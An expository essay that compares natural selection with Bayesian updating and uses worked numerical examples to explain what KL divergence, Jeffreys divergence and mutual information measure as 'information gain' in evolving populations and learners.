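# Selection and Bayesian updating as information gain: what KL divergence measures in evolved and trained systems

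## Bits, KL divergence and the update shared by selection and Bayes' rule

Natural selection changes how common each type of organism is in a population. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities when evidence comes in, changes how probable each hypothesis is. Both work by multiplication. A type that leaves twice the average number of offspring doubles its share of the next generation, and a hypothesis under which the evidence was twice as probable as average doubles in probability. Population shares and the probabilities of the hypotheses each sum to one, so the same measure can be used for changes in either.

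The usual measure of information gain is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions and can be expressed in bits. Biologists use it to measure what a population gains by selection, statisticians to measure how much data shift a belief, and engineers who tune language models with rewards to measure how far a model has moved from where it started. Whether the number of bits is also a measure of how much was learned depends on what the bits measure, which takes a few definitions to explain.

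### Surprise, entropy and code length

An event with probability p carries a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. In *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2012) compares an event of probability 1/32, which carries 5 bits, to one of probability 1/2, which carries 1 bit. Base-2 logarithms give surprise in bits; natural logarithms give it in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

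Shannon (1948) argued for a logarithmic measure of information in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory. He pointed out that adding a relay to a circuit doubles the number of states the circuit can take, and that it seems natural to count this as one more unit of capacity. Two punched cards should likewise hold twice as much as one, although the number of possible messages on them is the square of the number on one.

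The entropy of a distribution is the average surprise of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits. Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain, and for a given number of outcomes it is highest when all are equally likely.

It is also a length. Telegraph codes give E, the commonest letter in English, a single dot, and spend longer signals on Q, X and Z. The most economical code gives an outcome of probability p a codeword of log₂(1/p) binary digits, so the entropy is the average number of digits per outcome that such a code needs. (When the probabilities are not neat powers of one half, the code reaches this average only over long messages.)

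Now suppose that the frequencies change and the code stays as it was. Four symbols A, B, C and D once had probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the code gave them words of 1, 2, 3 and 3 digits. Their probabilities are now 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The old code spends 2.625 digits per symbol on the new messages, where a code fitted to the new frequencies would spend 1.75. The difference, 0.875 bits, is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old:

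D(new||old) = Σ new(i) × log₂[ new(i) / old(i) ]

Each term compares an outcome's new probability with its old one, and the average is weighted by the new probabilities. KL divergence is therefore the average extra code length from using a code based on the old distribution for data from the new one. Frank interprets a population after selection in the same way, with D(new||old) as the number of bits per individual saved by replacing a code based on the old type frequencies with one based on the new.

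Statisticians derive the same formula from the problem of telling two distributions apart. The ratio new(i)/old(i) measures how strongly observation i favours the new distribution over the old one, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio when the data come from the new distribution. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability 3/4, each toss provides on average 0.19 bits of evidence against the claim that the coin is fair.

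KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is not symmetric, so going from a fair coin to the three-in-four coin gives 0.19 bits, while going back gives 0.21. It is infinite if the new distribution gives any weight to something the old one ruled out. When all the probability ends up on a single possibility, it equals the surprise of that possibility under the old distribution. A learner who starts with 32 equally likely hypotheses and ends certain of one has moved 5 bits, the most that any evidence could move that learner.

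Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. For example, a bag holds two coins. Coin A lands heads three times in four, and coin B one time in four. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it. The entropy of the coin's identity is 1 bit before the toss and 0.81 bits after it, so the mutual information between the coin's identity and the result is 0.19 bits. If the coins were identical, it would be zero. Shannon showed that learning one variable never raises the average uncertainty about the other, although a particular observation can leave an observer less sure.

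### The two updates side by side

In its simplest form, selection acts on a population of types that breed true. The fitness of a type is its number of offspring per parent, and the update is:

new frequency = old frequency × fitness / mean fitness

Mathematicians call this the discrete replicator equation. Bayes' rule acts on a set of hypotheses. Each has a prior, its probability before an observation, and a likelihood, the probability that it gave to what the observer then saw. The posterior is its probability afterwards:

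posterior = prior × likelihood / average likelihood

*The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) sets out the correspondence term by term, and *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) gives much the same table. The numbers below come from a population that is half type A and half type B, where each A leaves three offspring and each B leaves one, and from the bag of two coins after the toss comes up heads.

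| Selection | Types A and B | Bayes' rule | Coins A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old frequency | 1/2 and 1/2 | Prior | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Fitness | 3 and 1 | Likelihood of heads | 3/4 and 1/4 |
| Mean fitness | 2 | Average likelihood | 1/2 |
| Relative fitness | 1.5 and 0.5 | Relative likelihood | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| New frequency | 3/4 and 1/4 | Posterior | 3/4 and 1/4 |

The fitnesses are four times the likelihoods. We should not expect them to be equal, since a likelihood is a probability and cannot exceed one, while a plant may leave a thousand seeds. The factor of four does not affect the result. Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, write fitness as a likelihood multiplied by a number that depends only on the state of the environment, and this number cancels when fitness is divided by its mean. Selection is driven by relative fitness, which is a type's number of offspring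 divided by the population average, and the Bayesian update is driven by the likelihood divided by the average likelihood. These ratios are the same in the example, so the KL divergence is also the same, at 0.19 bits in both columns.

The match between selection and Bayes' rule holds only for selection alone in an infinite population, as Iacovacci stresses. Mutation moves individuals from one type to another, which no likelihood does, and in a finite population chance also changes the frequencies. The selection formula is also more general, because a type's fitness may depend on which other types are present, as when a predator learns to look for the most common colour of prey. The likelihood of a hypothesis does not depend on how probable its rivals are. Harper therefore treats Bayes' rule as a special case of the selection formula, and Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent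 Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) likewise derives Bayesian updating as an especially simple replicator equation. Researchers still dispute whether the match is more than algebraic.

### Why fitness belongs on a logarithmic scale

Fitness multiplies from one generation to the next, so log fitness, the logarithm of a type's number of offspring, adds. For example, a lineage that doubles one year and halves the next returns to its original size. The base-2 logarithms of its growth factors are +1 and −1, and their average of zero correctly indicates no net growth. The growth factors themselves average 1.25, which would wrongly imply growth of 25% a year.

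The two-type example shows the same thing for competition between types. Types A and B start in equal numbers, and after successive generations A outnumbers B by 3 to 1, 9 to 1 and 27 to 1. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio grows by log₂3, or about 1.58 bits, each generation. Likewise, each further head from the same coin adds 1.58 bits to the log odds that it is coin A. Statisticians have long added up evidence this way.

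Separate causes of success within one generation combine similarly. If a plant's chance of surviving the winter and the number of seeds it sets are independent, its expected fitness is the product of the two, so their logarithms add, as Bettencourt and colleagues note. They give this as a reason to analyse growth rates rather than raw fitness, especially where selection is strong.

Frank has a more direct argument. Rearranging the selection formula gives a type's relative fitness as its new frequency divided by its old one. Ratios have a natural logarithmic scale, and the logarithm of this one, log(new/old), is the term that KL divergence averages. A biologist who works with log fitness is therefore already working in units of information. Log fitness differs from the logarithm of relative fitness only by the logarithm of mean fitness, which is the same for all types.

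The same holds when change is continuous. The logarithm of a type's frequency changes at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness, where fitness is a growth rate and so already logarithmic. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) interprets this difference as the rate at which evidence for a hypothesis accumulates.

### How the two subjects met

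By the 1920s R. A. Fisher, a founder of both modern statistics and population genetics, had a measure of information that describes how sharply a distribution responds when one of its parameters changes, but he never used it to analyse selection. Shannon's 1948 paper dealt with telephones and telegraphs. Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, generalized Shannon's definition and distinguished it from Fisher's. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, they had in mind the statistical problem of discriminating between populations. In 1956 John Kelly connected information with the growth of a gambler's wealth. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, brought bits into genetics by defining genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability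 that the same genetic constitution would arise by chance.

These ideas were long treated separately. George Price, a theorist of selection, complained that his field lacked a clear concept of selection, much as communication theory had lacked a concept of information before the engineer Ralph Hartley supplied one in 1928. Frank (2009), in *Natural Selection Maximizes Fisher Information*, quotes the complaint and proposes Fisher's measure as the natural metric of selection. Harper and Shalizi independently published the match between selection and Bayes' rule in the same year. Frank (2012) connected the rise in log fitness with KL divergence, and Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the scheme to the algorithms that train neural networks.

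### Three questions in one word

"Information gain" can mean that a distribution moved a long way, that it came closer to some target, or that its movement reflects something outside it. These meanings differ even in the two-type population, and they have to be assessed separately in every case, including a single round of selection, a gambler, a genome, a language model tuned on rewards, and an agent whose rewards fit two different goals.

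D(new||old) measures how far the distribution moved, and Harper cites it as the information gained in passing from prior to posterior. It is 0.19 bits whether type A rises from one half of the population to three quarters or falls from one half to one quarter.

A population's progress toward a target distribution is D(target||old) minus D(target||new). Suppose the target is a population of type A alone and the starting population is half A, which puts it 1 bit from the target. If A rises to three quarters, 0.42 bits remain, a gain of 0.58 bits. If A falls to one quarter, 2 bits remain, a loss of 1 bit. Both changes move the population equally far from its starting point, so the size of a change doesn't measure progress toward the target.

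The distance moved and the progress are both averages of log relative fitness, since log(new/old) is the logarithm of relative fitness. They differ because the distance moved is the average over the new population and the progress is the average over the target.

Harper calls D(target||current) the potential information of the system. His targets are evolutionarily stable states, which are mixtures of types that selection restores after a small disturbance. He proves that if every type is present in the stable mixture, selection reduces the potential information in each generation once the population is close enough to that mixture. The theorem depends on the target being determined by the fitnesses. The change in D(target||current) can also be calculated for a target that an observer has picked, such as the behaviour a designer hoped for, but then nothing guarantees that it will fall.

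A population that drifts at random changes its composition without gaining information about its surroundings. In a small population, for example, type A can rise from one half to three quarters because a few of its members happened to breed. The population has then moved 0.19 bits and come 0.58 bits closer to the all-A target, yet its composition carries no information about the environment, because the same rise was equally likely in any environment. Detecting this requires a comparison across the environments that might have occurred, which mutual information provides. For a Bayesian with the bag of coins, the average of D(posterior||prior) over heads and tails is 0.19 bits, exactly the mutual information between coin and toss. This equality holds for Bayesian updating in general, provided that the observer's prior and likelihoods are correct.

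Even mutual information leaves some of this question open. Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineer's problem, and Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, warned that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can be equivalent in information. Frank (2018), in *The Price Equation Program*, makes the same separation in the theory of selection, between the frequencies of types and whatever values an observer attaches to them. This separation makes the mathematics very general, but it leaves unspecified what the information is about, and as Frank wrote in his 2012 article, "predictability is always predictability about something". His remedy there is to add a meaningful scale, such as the average of a trait, and calculate how many bits correspond to a given shift along it.

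A researcher still has to choose which environmental variable to measure information about, because mutual information can't distinguish between variables that always occur together. Suppose a plant population has lived only in places that were either both dry and salty or neither, and a new type has spread in the dry, salty ones. The plant's type then has the same mutual information with drought as with salt. Finding out which of the two the plants had adapted to would require observing them where only one is present, such as in a dry place without salt.

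## One round of selection among three types

Suppose that three types of bacteria live with an antibiotic. Type A has no copy of a gene that breaks the drug down, type B has one copy and type C has two. Each copy doubles the number of offspring, so A leaves one, B leaves two and C leaves four. If the types start at frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, mean fitness is 1.9, and one round of selection has these results:

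| Type | Old frequency | Fitness | Relative fitness | New frequency | log₂(new/old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.526 | 0.263 | −0.926 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 1.053 | 0.316 | +0.074 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 2.105 | 0.421 | +1.074 |

Averaging the last column, weighted by the new frequencies, gives D(new||old) = 0.232 bits. Weighting by the old frequencies instead and changing the sign gives D(old||new) = 0.226 bits. Their sum, 0.458 bits, is the Jeffreys divergence between the two populations.

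Because each gene copy doubles fitness, a type's log₂ fitness is its number of copies. The bacteria averaged 0.7 copies before selection and 1.158 after. Mean log₂ fitness therefore rose by 0.458, which equals the Jeffreys divergence.

The entropy of the population rises from 1.49 to 1.56 bits because the three types are now more evenly mixed, so this gain is not a fall in entropy. A code fitted to the old frequencies would use 0.232 more bits per bacterium on the new population than a code fitted to the new frequencies.

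### Why the two numbers agree

Frank proved in 2012 that the rise in mean log fitness due to selection equals the Jeffreys divergence for any number of types and any strength of selection. The proof is short. Write w(i) for the fitness of type i and W for mean fitness, so that the selection formula is:

new(i) = old(i) × w(i) / W

Solving for fitness and taking logarithms gives:

log w(i) = log W + log[ new(i) / old(i) ]

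Selection changes the frequencies and leaves the fitness of each type alone, so mean log fitness rises by:

Σ [ new(i) − old(i) ] × log w(i)

Now substitute the expression for log w(i). The term log W is the same for every type, and the changes in frequency sum to zero, so log W drops out. The rise is:

Σ [ new(i) − old(i) ] × log[ new(i) / old(i) ]

Multiplying out the first bracket gives two sums. The first, Σ new(i) log[new(i)/old(i)], is D(new||old). The second, −Σ old(i) log[new(i)/old(i)], is D(old||new), because inverting a ratio changes the sign of its logarithm.

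The change in mean log fitness due to selection can differ from the total change. Suppose the antibiotic dose drops just after the round, so a second gene copy no longer helps and type C leaves two offspring instead of four. Mean log₂ fitness is then 0.737, only 0.037 above where it began. In Frank's accounting, selection still contributed 0.458 bits, and the change in the environment took away 0.421. Such a loss can also occur without any outside change. When selection favours mothers who bear more daughters, daughters become common and the advantage of bearing them shrinks. Mean log fitness stops rising when these losses, or losses from mutation, balance the gain from selection.

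### Variance in fitness

Biologists used variance in fitness to measure the strength of selection long before they used bits. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, equates the rate at which selection raises fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. For the bacteria, which breed true, the variance in fitness is 1.29. Dividing it by the mean fitness of 1.9 gives 0.679, the amount by which mean fitness rises, to 2.579. Dividing by 1.9 again gives the variance in relative fitness, 0.357, which equals the 35.7% rise in mean fitness.

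The Jeffreys divergence measures the same improvement on a logarithmic scale. Frank converts the improvement into the divergence exactly, by multiplying the variance in fitness by the regression slope of log fitness on fitness and dividing by mean fitness. Here that is 1.29 × 0.674 / 1.9, or 0.458 bits.

Under weak selection the conversion becomes simpler. Let a(i) be the relative fitness of type i minus one. Its average over the old population is zero, and the average of its square is V, the variance in relative fitness. For small a, the natural logarithm of 1 + a is close to a − a²/2, so in nats:

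D(new||old) = Σ old(i) × [1 + a(i)] × ln[1 + a(i)] ≈ V/2

D(old||new) = −Σ old(i) × ln[1 + a(i)] ≈ V/2

The Jeffreys divergence is therefore close to V, and D(new||old) is close to half of it. The approximation is already good when each gene copy adds only a tenth of an offspring:

| Fitnesses | Variance in relative fitness | Jeffreys divergence (nats) | D(new‖old) (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.357 | 0.317 | 0.161 |
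| 1, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.00533 | 0.00523 | 0.00263 |

Many measures of divergence agree in this limit, so we can't use weak selection to decide which is right. Frank argues that only the Jeffreys divergence is correct for strong selection too, because it alone gives the rise in mean log fitness. That follows if log fitness is the quantity of interest. But if type A left no offspring, its log fitness would be minus infinity, and so would the mean before selection. The Jeffreys divergence would then be infinite, while D(new||old) would be 1.09 bits and the variance in relative fitness 1.24.

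Selection by a lethal drug is not unusual, and for such cases D(new||old) is the more useful of the two divergences. LaGatta (2022), in *The Mathematics of Evolution*, builds a theory around it, calling it "selective entropy" and reversing its sign. He proves that D(new||old) sets a lower limit on the variance in relative fitness. The variance equals this limit when some individuals die and the rest breed equally. For example, if half of the population dies in this way, D(new||old) is 1 bit and the variance in relative fitness is 1, the smallest possible for that divergence.

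### Running the round again

Now let the antibiotic stay, with the same fitnesses in every round. Type C takes over, and the possible measures of "information accumulated" separate quickly. In this table each row compares the population after some number of rounds with the original one:

| Rounds | Frequency of C | Rise in mean log₂ fitness | D(now‖start) in bits | Jeffreys divergence from start in bits |
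|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.458 | 0.232 | 0.458 |
| 2 | 0.653 | 0.851 | 0.809 | 1.702 |
| 3 | 0.815 | 1.083 | 1.378 | 3.250 |
| 5 | 0.953 | 1.251 | 2.006 | 6.253 |
| 10 | 0.9985 | 1.299 | 2.305 | 12.985 |
| Limit | 1 | 1.3 | 2.322 | no limit |

Mean log₂ fitness starts at 0.7 and can't exceed 2, the log₂ fitness of type C, so it can rise by at most 1.3. Each round's increase equals that round's Jeffreys divergence, so the divergences add up to the total rise.

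As type C takes over the population, D(now||start) approaches log₂5, or 2.32 bits, which is the surprise of drawing C from the original population, where it made up one fifth. The size of C's fitness advantage affects how quickly the population approaches this limit, but not the limit itself. With fitnesses of 1, 1.1 and 1.2, the limit would still be 2.32 bits.

The Jeffreys divergence between the starting and current populations keeps growing with each round. Over t rounds, each type's log fitness is multiplied by t, so the divergence equals t times the rise in mean log₂ fitness. After ten rounds that rise is 1.2985, which gives a divergence of 12.985 bits. Almost all of the later growth comes from D(start||now), which increases as type A, half of the original population, becomes rarer. The tenth round barely changes the population but still adds about 1.3 bits to the divergence.

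The sum of D(new||old) over successive rounds approaches only 0.61 bits, about a quarter of the divergence between the endpoints. The sum is smaller because KL divergence behaves more like a squared distance than a distance, and the squares of several short steps add up to less than the square of one long step. Such sums also depend on what counts as a step. If each round is split into two half-rounds with fitnesses of 1, √2 and 2, the population passes through the same frequencies as before, but the summed Jeffreys divergences approach 0.65 bits instead of 1.3.

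The same takeover by the same type can therefore amount to 0.61 bits, 1.3 bits, 2.32 bits or an unlimited number of bits, depending on the divergence used, the starting population and, for a sum over rounds, the length of a round. A claim about "the information accumulated" needs to specify these.

The figure of 2.32 bits has the longest history in genetics. A neutral type, one with no advantage, takes over by chance with a probability equal to its starting frequency, so Kimura's measure of genetic information also gives log₂5 here. The blogger charlesr-w, reviewing such results, calls the same quantity the cost of fixing a new variant. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) criticizes Kimura's method for allowing a single fixation to create more than one bit. The objection has some force, because a reader might expect the choice between two versions of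 a gene to be worth at most one bit, but Kimura's measure gives more whenever the winner began at a frequency below one half. His figure measures how unlikely the outcome was at the start, not how many alternatives selection had to choose between.

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022) measures the divergence from the distribution that would hold without selection, rather than from the starting population. The choice matters when mutation and chance also change the frequencies.

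### Is it information about the environment?

Frank interprets these quantities as information that a population gains about its environment. His 2009 article compared selection to measurement. Individuals differ in survival and reproduction, and the resulting changes in frequency measure how badly the population was matched to its environment. He showed that the variance in fitness has the form of Fisher information, and divided it into a part that genes pass on and a part that the next generation loses. If half of the variance in fitness were heritable, the population would retain half of the Fisher information. Fisher's theorem then means that selection raises fitness at a rate equal to the information about the environment that the genes capture. Frank left open whether this was only an interesting analogy or something deeper.

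By 2012 Frank was more confident. He wrote that selection causes populations to accumulate information about the environment. He recommended this interpretation over the statistical one, though he granted that the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either.

The Jeffreys divergence equals the rise in mean log fitness because relative fitness is defined as new frequency divided by old frequency. The equality therefore holds for any set of shares that sum to one. If a saver shifts the money in three accounts from 50%, 30% and 20% of the total to 26.3%, 31.6% and 42.1%, the result is the same 0.458 bits, whether she chose the new shares by studying interest rates or by rolling dice.

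The Jeffreys divergence is also the same in either direction. If the antibiotic disappears after one round and each gene copy becomes a burden, so that A now leaves four offspring, B two and C one, a second round returns the population to exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Mean log fitness, calculated with the new fitnesses, again rises by 0.458 bits. Adding the two rounds gives 0.916 bits of accumulated information, yet the population is the same as it was before exposure to the antibiotic. Each 0.458 correctly measures the improvement under its own round's conditions, but calling the total "accumulated" is misleading because neither round can be recovered from the final frequencies.

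Doubts about the informational interpretation predate Frank's identity. Frank reports that Kimura wrote down the expression for weak selection in 1958 and that the statistician A. W. F. Edwards recognized it as Fisher information in 2000. But Edwards thought the connection gave little insight into selection. Frank agrees with him about the earlier work, which treated time as the unknown parameter. Fisher information is always about some parameter, and selection does not give a population information about time.

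Frank answers this by tying the bits to a trait the biologist chooses. For example, suppose plant heights in a field follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and selection raises the mean by 5 cm without changing the spread. The gain in mean log fitness is the squared shift divided by the variance, or 0.25 nats (0.36 bits). The bits now correspond to centimetres of height, but we still can't tell from them what favoured tall plants, and a fall of 5 cm would give the same number.

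A related limit, from his 2009 article, is that observed changes in frequency determine only the product of the strength of selection and how long it acted. One round with fitnesses of 1, 2 and 4 produces the same frequencies as two rounds with fitnesses of 1, √2 and 2. Counts taken before and after therefore can't distinguish a strong dose of antibiotic from a weaker one that lasted longer.

Frank later weakened the claim in *Simple unity among the fundamental equations of science* (2019). The paper starts from the Price equation, which splits the change in any average into a part due to changing frequencies and a part due to changing values. KL divergence, Jeffreys divergence and Fisher information all follow from this equation once the frequencies sum to one. "There is no essential need for an underlying notion of 'information'", Frank writes, although he still finds the interpretation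 useful. On this account, selection and information theory share formulas because both deal with quantities that have a fixed total. This explains the match well, but it also means the match is not evidence that selection is a kind of learning.

Critics have dismissed the Price equation as a tautology. LaGatta reports that Frank sees this as a strength, because an identity lets a biologist separate the effects of selection from everything else and study each in turn. LaGatta adds that a general theorem can't explain anything by itself and needs data or a model of a particular case. This seems right, since an accounting identity can organize evidence about bacteria and antibiotics but can't provide it.

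In his 2025 paper, Frank explains where that evidence would enter. A biologist who knows only the old and new frequencies can define fitness as their ratio, but the identity is then purely descriptive. If the biologist instead measures fitness separately, say by growing each type alone with the drug, those measurements can be used to predict the new frequencies, and the prediction could be wrong. Frank also describes selection as an inductive process, in which the population starts from the frequency changes and in effect infers the hidden rules behind them. This description, like the ratio definition, makes no prediction that could be tested.

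The paper's main addition is the force-metric-bias law, in which the change in a trait's average is the force times the metric, plus a bias term for direct changes to the trait, such as mutation, and a noise term for chance. The force is the slope of fitness on the trait, and the metric, for a population, is the trait's variance. Among the bacteria, relative fitness rises by 0.751 per gene copy on the best-fitting line, and the variance in copy number is 0.61. Their product is 0.458, the rise in the average number of copies. Many training algorithms for neural networks have the same form, with the gradient of a performance score as the force.

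Frank describes the law as "not an empirical hypothesis but rather a universal mathematical structure", so its fit to both evolution and machine learning is no evidence that either has internalized an objective. He also notes that a constraint may keep frequencies from following the performance score. In that case, relative fitness still describes which types grew, but it no longer measures how well they performed.

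To test whether the bacteria carry information about the antibiotic, we need a second environment for comparison. Suppose the drug was equally likely to be present or absent, and that without it all three types leave the same number of offspring. The frequencies are then 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421 after a round with the drug, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after a round without it. The type of one randomly drawn bacterium carries 0.056 bits of mutual information with the presence of the drug. A full census of a population too large for chance to matter would reveal whether the drug was present, which is 1 bit of information. Neither figure equals the 0.232 or 0.458 bits of the original round.

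## A Bayesian learner with hypotheses in place of organisms

The mix of bacterial types shifted by 0.232 bits in one round with the antibiotic, but a single bacterium's type carried 0.056 bits of information about whether the drug was present. The same difference appears in statistics, where the arithmetic is simpler because each hypothesis assigns a probability to every result in advance.

Suppose a learner has a coin that is either fair or biased to land heads eight times in ten, and she gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. Before the first toss, the likelihood of heads averaged over the two hypotheses is 0.65. Progress toward the truth is again the fall in D(truth||belief), which here is the logarithm of the ratio of the true hypothesis's posterior to its prior.

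| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Belief in the biased coin afterwards | 0.615 | 0.286 |
| D(posterior‖prior), in bits | 0.039 | 0.137 |
| Progress if the coin is fair, in bits | −0.379 | +0.515 |
| Progress if the coin is biased, in bits | +0.300 | −0.807 |

If the coin is fair and lands heads, D(posterior||prior) is 0.039 bits. By the usual definition the learner has gained that much information, although she is now 0.379 bits further from the truth. She made no mistake, since heads is more probable with the biased coin. Work on selection commonly uses this definition too. *Replicator equations and the principle of minimal production of information* (2009) treats any change in the frequencies of types as production of information, measured by the KL divergence between the initial and current distributions, and in this sense the misled learner has also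 produced information.

### Why the average is mutual information

The 0.039 bits means more when we average it with what tails would have given. Write P(h) for the prior of hypothesis h, P(x) for the average likelihood of result x, and P(h|x) for the posterior. The expected divergence, with each result weighted as the prior predicts it, is:

Σ P(x) × P(h|x) × log[ P(h|x) / P(h) ]

where the sum runs over all results and hypotheses. Splitting the logarithm gives two sums:

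Σ P(x) × P(h|x) × log[ 1/P(h) ] − Σ P(x) × P(h|x) × log[ 1/P(h|x) ]

The first sum equals the entropy of the prior, because the posteriors weighted by P(x) average to the prior. The second is the average entropy of the posterior. Their difference is the average reduction in uncertainty about the hypothesis, which is the mutual information between hypothesis and data. For the coin, it is 0.65 × 0.039 + 0.35 × 0.137 = 0.073 bits.

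The proof requires averaging over results because a single posterior can differ from the prior. A learner who is 90% sure that the coin is fair becomes less sure after seeing heads. Her entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.61 bits, so the divergence D(posterior||prior), which is 0.018 bits, does not measure a reduction in her uncertainty.

Progress toward the truth has the same average. The first toss brings the learner with equal priors closer to the truth by an average of 0.068 bits if the coin is fair and 0.078 bits if it is biased. The mean of the two is again 0.073 bits. Each figure is the KL divergence of the coin's real probabilities from the learner's predictions, so neither can be negative. She can therefore expect to approach the truth, provided that one of her hypotheses is true.

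If neither hypothesis is true, the bits can measure a change in belief that isn't information about anything. Suppose the coin lands heads 65% of the time, which is exactly the probability the learner gives heads on the first toss. That toss still changes her beliefs by an average of 0.073 bits, although both her hypotheses are wrong.

### The most that a hypothesis can gain

Over many tosses, the learner's predictions become hard to beat. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule shows why:

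log likelihood − log average likelihood = log posterior − log prior

The left side is the hypothesis's lead over the population average in that round. The posterior after one toss is the prior for the next, so when we add up the rounds, all the intermediate beliefs cancel:

sum of leads = log[ final belief / first belief ] ≤ log( 1 / first belief )

The inequality holds because no belief can exceed one. In this run of five tosses, the leads of the biased coin add up to 0.53 bits, which is log₂(0.724/0.5):

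| Toss | Result | Likelihood under the biased coin | Average likelihood | Lead in bits | Belief in the biased coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | 0.8 | 0.650 | +0.30 | 0.615 |
| 2 | Heads | 0.8 | 0.685 | +0.22 | 0.719 |
| 3 | Tails | 0.2 | 0.284 | −0.51 | 0.506 |
| 4 | Heads | 0.8 | 0.652 | +0.30 | 0.621 |
| 5 | Heads | 0.8 | 0.686 | +0.22 | 0.724 |

The average likelihood is the probability that the learner gave to each result. The sum of the leads is therefore how many more bits a code based on her predictions would need than one based on the biased coin. If she starts with two equally probable hypotheses, she can never fall more than 1 bit behind the better one, however many tosses there are. With 1,024 equally probable hypotheses, the limit is 10 bits. These limits hold for any sequence of results, even one chosen by an opponent to make her predict badly. If the hypotheses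 were bettors and the beliefs their shares of a common pool, the sum would be the winner's gain over the pool.

The biased coin's lead over the fair coin has no such cap. If the coin is biased, that lead grows by 0.28 bits per toss. Its lead over the average stops growing because the biased coin comes to dominate the average.

The same algebra applies to selection, with the terms renamed. Frank wrote log fitness as the logarithm of mean fitness plus log(new/old), and summing this over generations gives the same cancellation. A type that starts at frequency q can therefore gain at most log₂(1/q) bits of log relative fitness from standing variation, meaning the differences already present in the population. This limit is the 2.32 bits found earlier for the bacteria with two gene copies, which began as one fifth of the population, and 19.9 bits for a type that begins as one in a million.

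Once a type has taken over, its relative fitness is one, and selection can add nothing until new variation appears. The cap holds even if fitnesses change from year to year or depend on which types are common, because it depends only on relative fitness being the new frequency divided by the old. It fails when there is mutation. If mutation turns some of the fitter type back into less fit types every generation, selection can raise the fitter type's frequency again each time, and the sum of leads grows without limit while the frequencies stay the same.

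### Where repeated updating leads

A learner with a true hypothesis on her list can expect to approach it. Harper's theorem on potential information is the counterpart for selection, with an evolutionarily stable state in place of the truth. In such a state, the stable mixture of types would outreproduce any slightly different population under the conditions which that population creates. When frequencies change continuously, the divergence D(stable||current), in nats, changes at the rate:

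(average fitness of the current population) − (average fitness of the stable mixture)

with both averages using the fitnesses that hold in the current population. By the definition of stability this is negative nearby, so the divergence falls. This holds only near a stable mixture that contains every type, and without mutation or chance. Fryer (2012), in *The Kullback-Leibler Divergence as a Lyapunov Function for Incentive Based Game Dynamics*, extends the result to a wider class of rules for how strategies spread in games.

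The result does not hold for populations that change one generation at a time, although Harper also claims it for them. His proof reverses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. In one counterexample, a rock-paper-scissors population, each individual leaves 2 offspring, plus 1.1 times the share of the type it beats, minus the share of the type that beats it. The stable state is one third of each type. If the population starts with 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, D(stable||current) rises in one generation from 0.0137 to 0.0147 bits, and the population spirals outward. If the baseline is 20 offspring instead of 2, each contest matters less and the divergence falls, as in continuous time.

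Harper compares the stable state to the true distribution in statistics. The comparison is limited because a true hypothesis describes something outside the learner. In rock-paper-scissors, fitness depends entirely on the other players, so the equal mixture of the three strategies describes nothing outside the population.

In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, Shalizi studies a learner whose hypotheses are all false. For each hypothesis, he calculates the per-observation KL divergence of the true data source from that hypothesis. Under his assumptions, belief concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence, and any other hypothesis loses probability exponentially, at a rate equal to the amount by which its divergence exceeds the minimum. The assumptions concern both the prior and the source, so the learner can't verify them by inspecting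 her prior.

A coin that lands heads 65% of the time is halfway between the learner's two hypotheses, a fair coin and one that lands heads 80% of the time. But its divergence is 0.066 bits from the fair coin and 0.088 bits from the biased one, so each toss shifts the log odds toward "fair" by 0.022 bits on average. The learner eventually becomes certain, wrongly, that the coin is fair, and in doing so gains 1 bit, the most her prior allowed.

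In Shalizi's own example, a source emits 0s and 1s, with the 1s always in blocks of even length. The learner considers every model that predicts the next digit from some fixed number of earlier ones and gives each continuation at least a little probability. None of these models is right, because the next digit can depend on whether the current run of 1s is odd or even so far, and the run can be longer than any fixed memory. Her beliefs never settle and keep drifting to models with longer memories, but her predictions converge on the best possible ones. She never learns that the source can't produce the sequence 010, because every model she considers gives it some probability.

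### Is selection a kind of inference?

Shalizi reports that he first found these results by thinking of hypotheses as replicators and likelihood as fitness. This is good evidence that the analogy can be useful, though here it helped statistics. Frank complained in 2012 that biology had gained nothing comparable. He wrote that the Bayesian analogy provides "little more than a match of labels", and left open whether anyone could develop it into something better.

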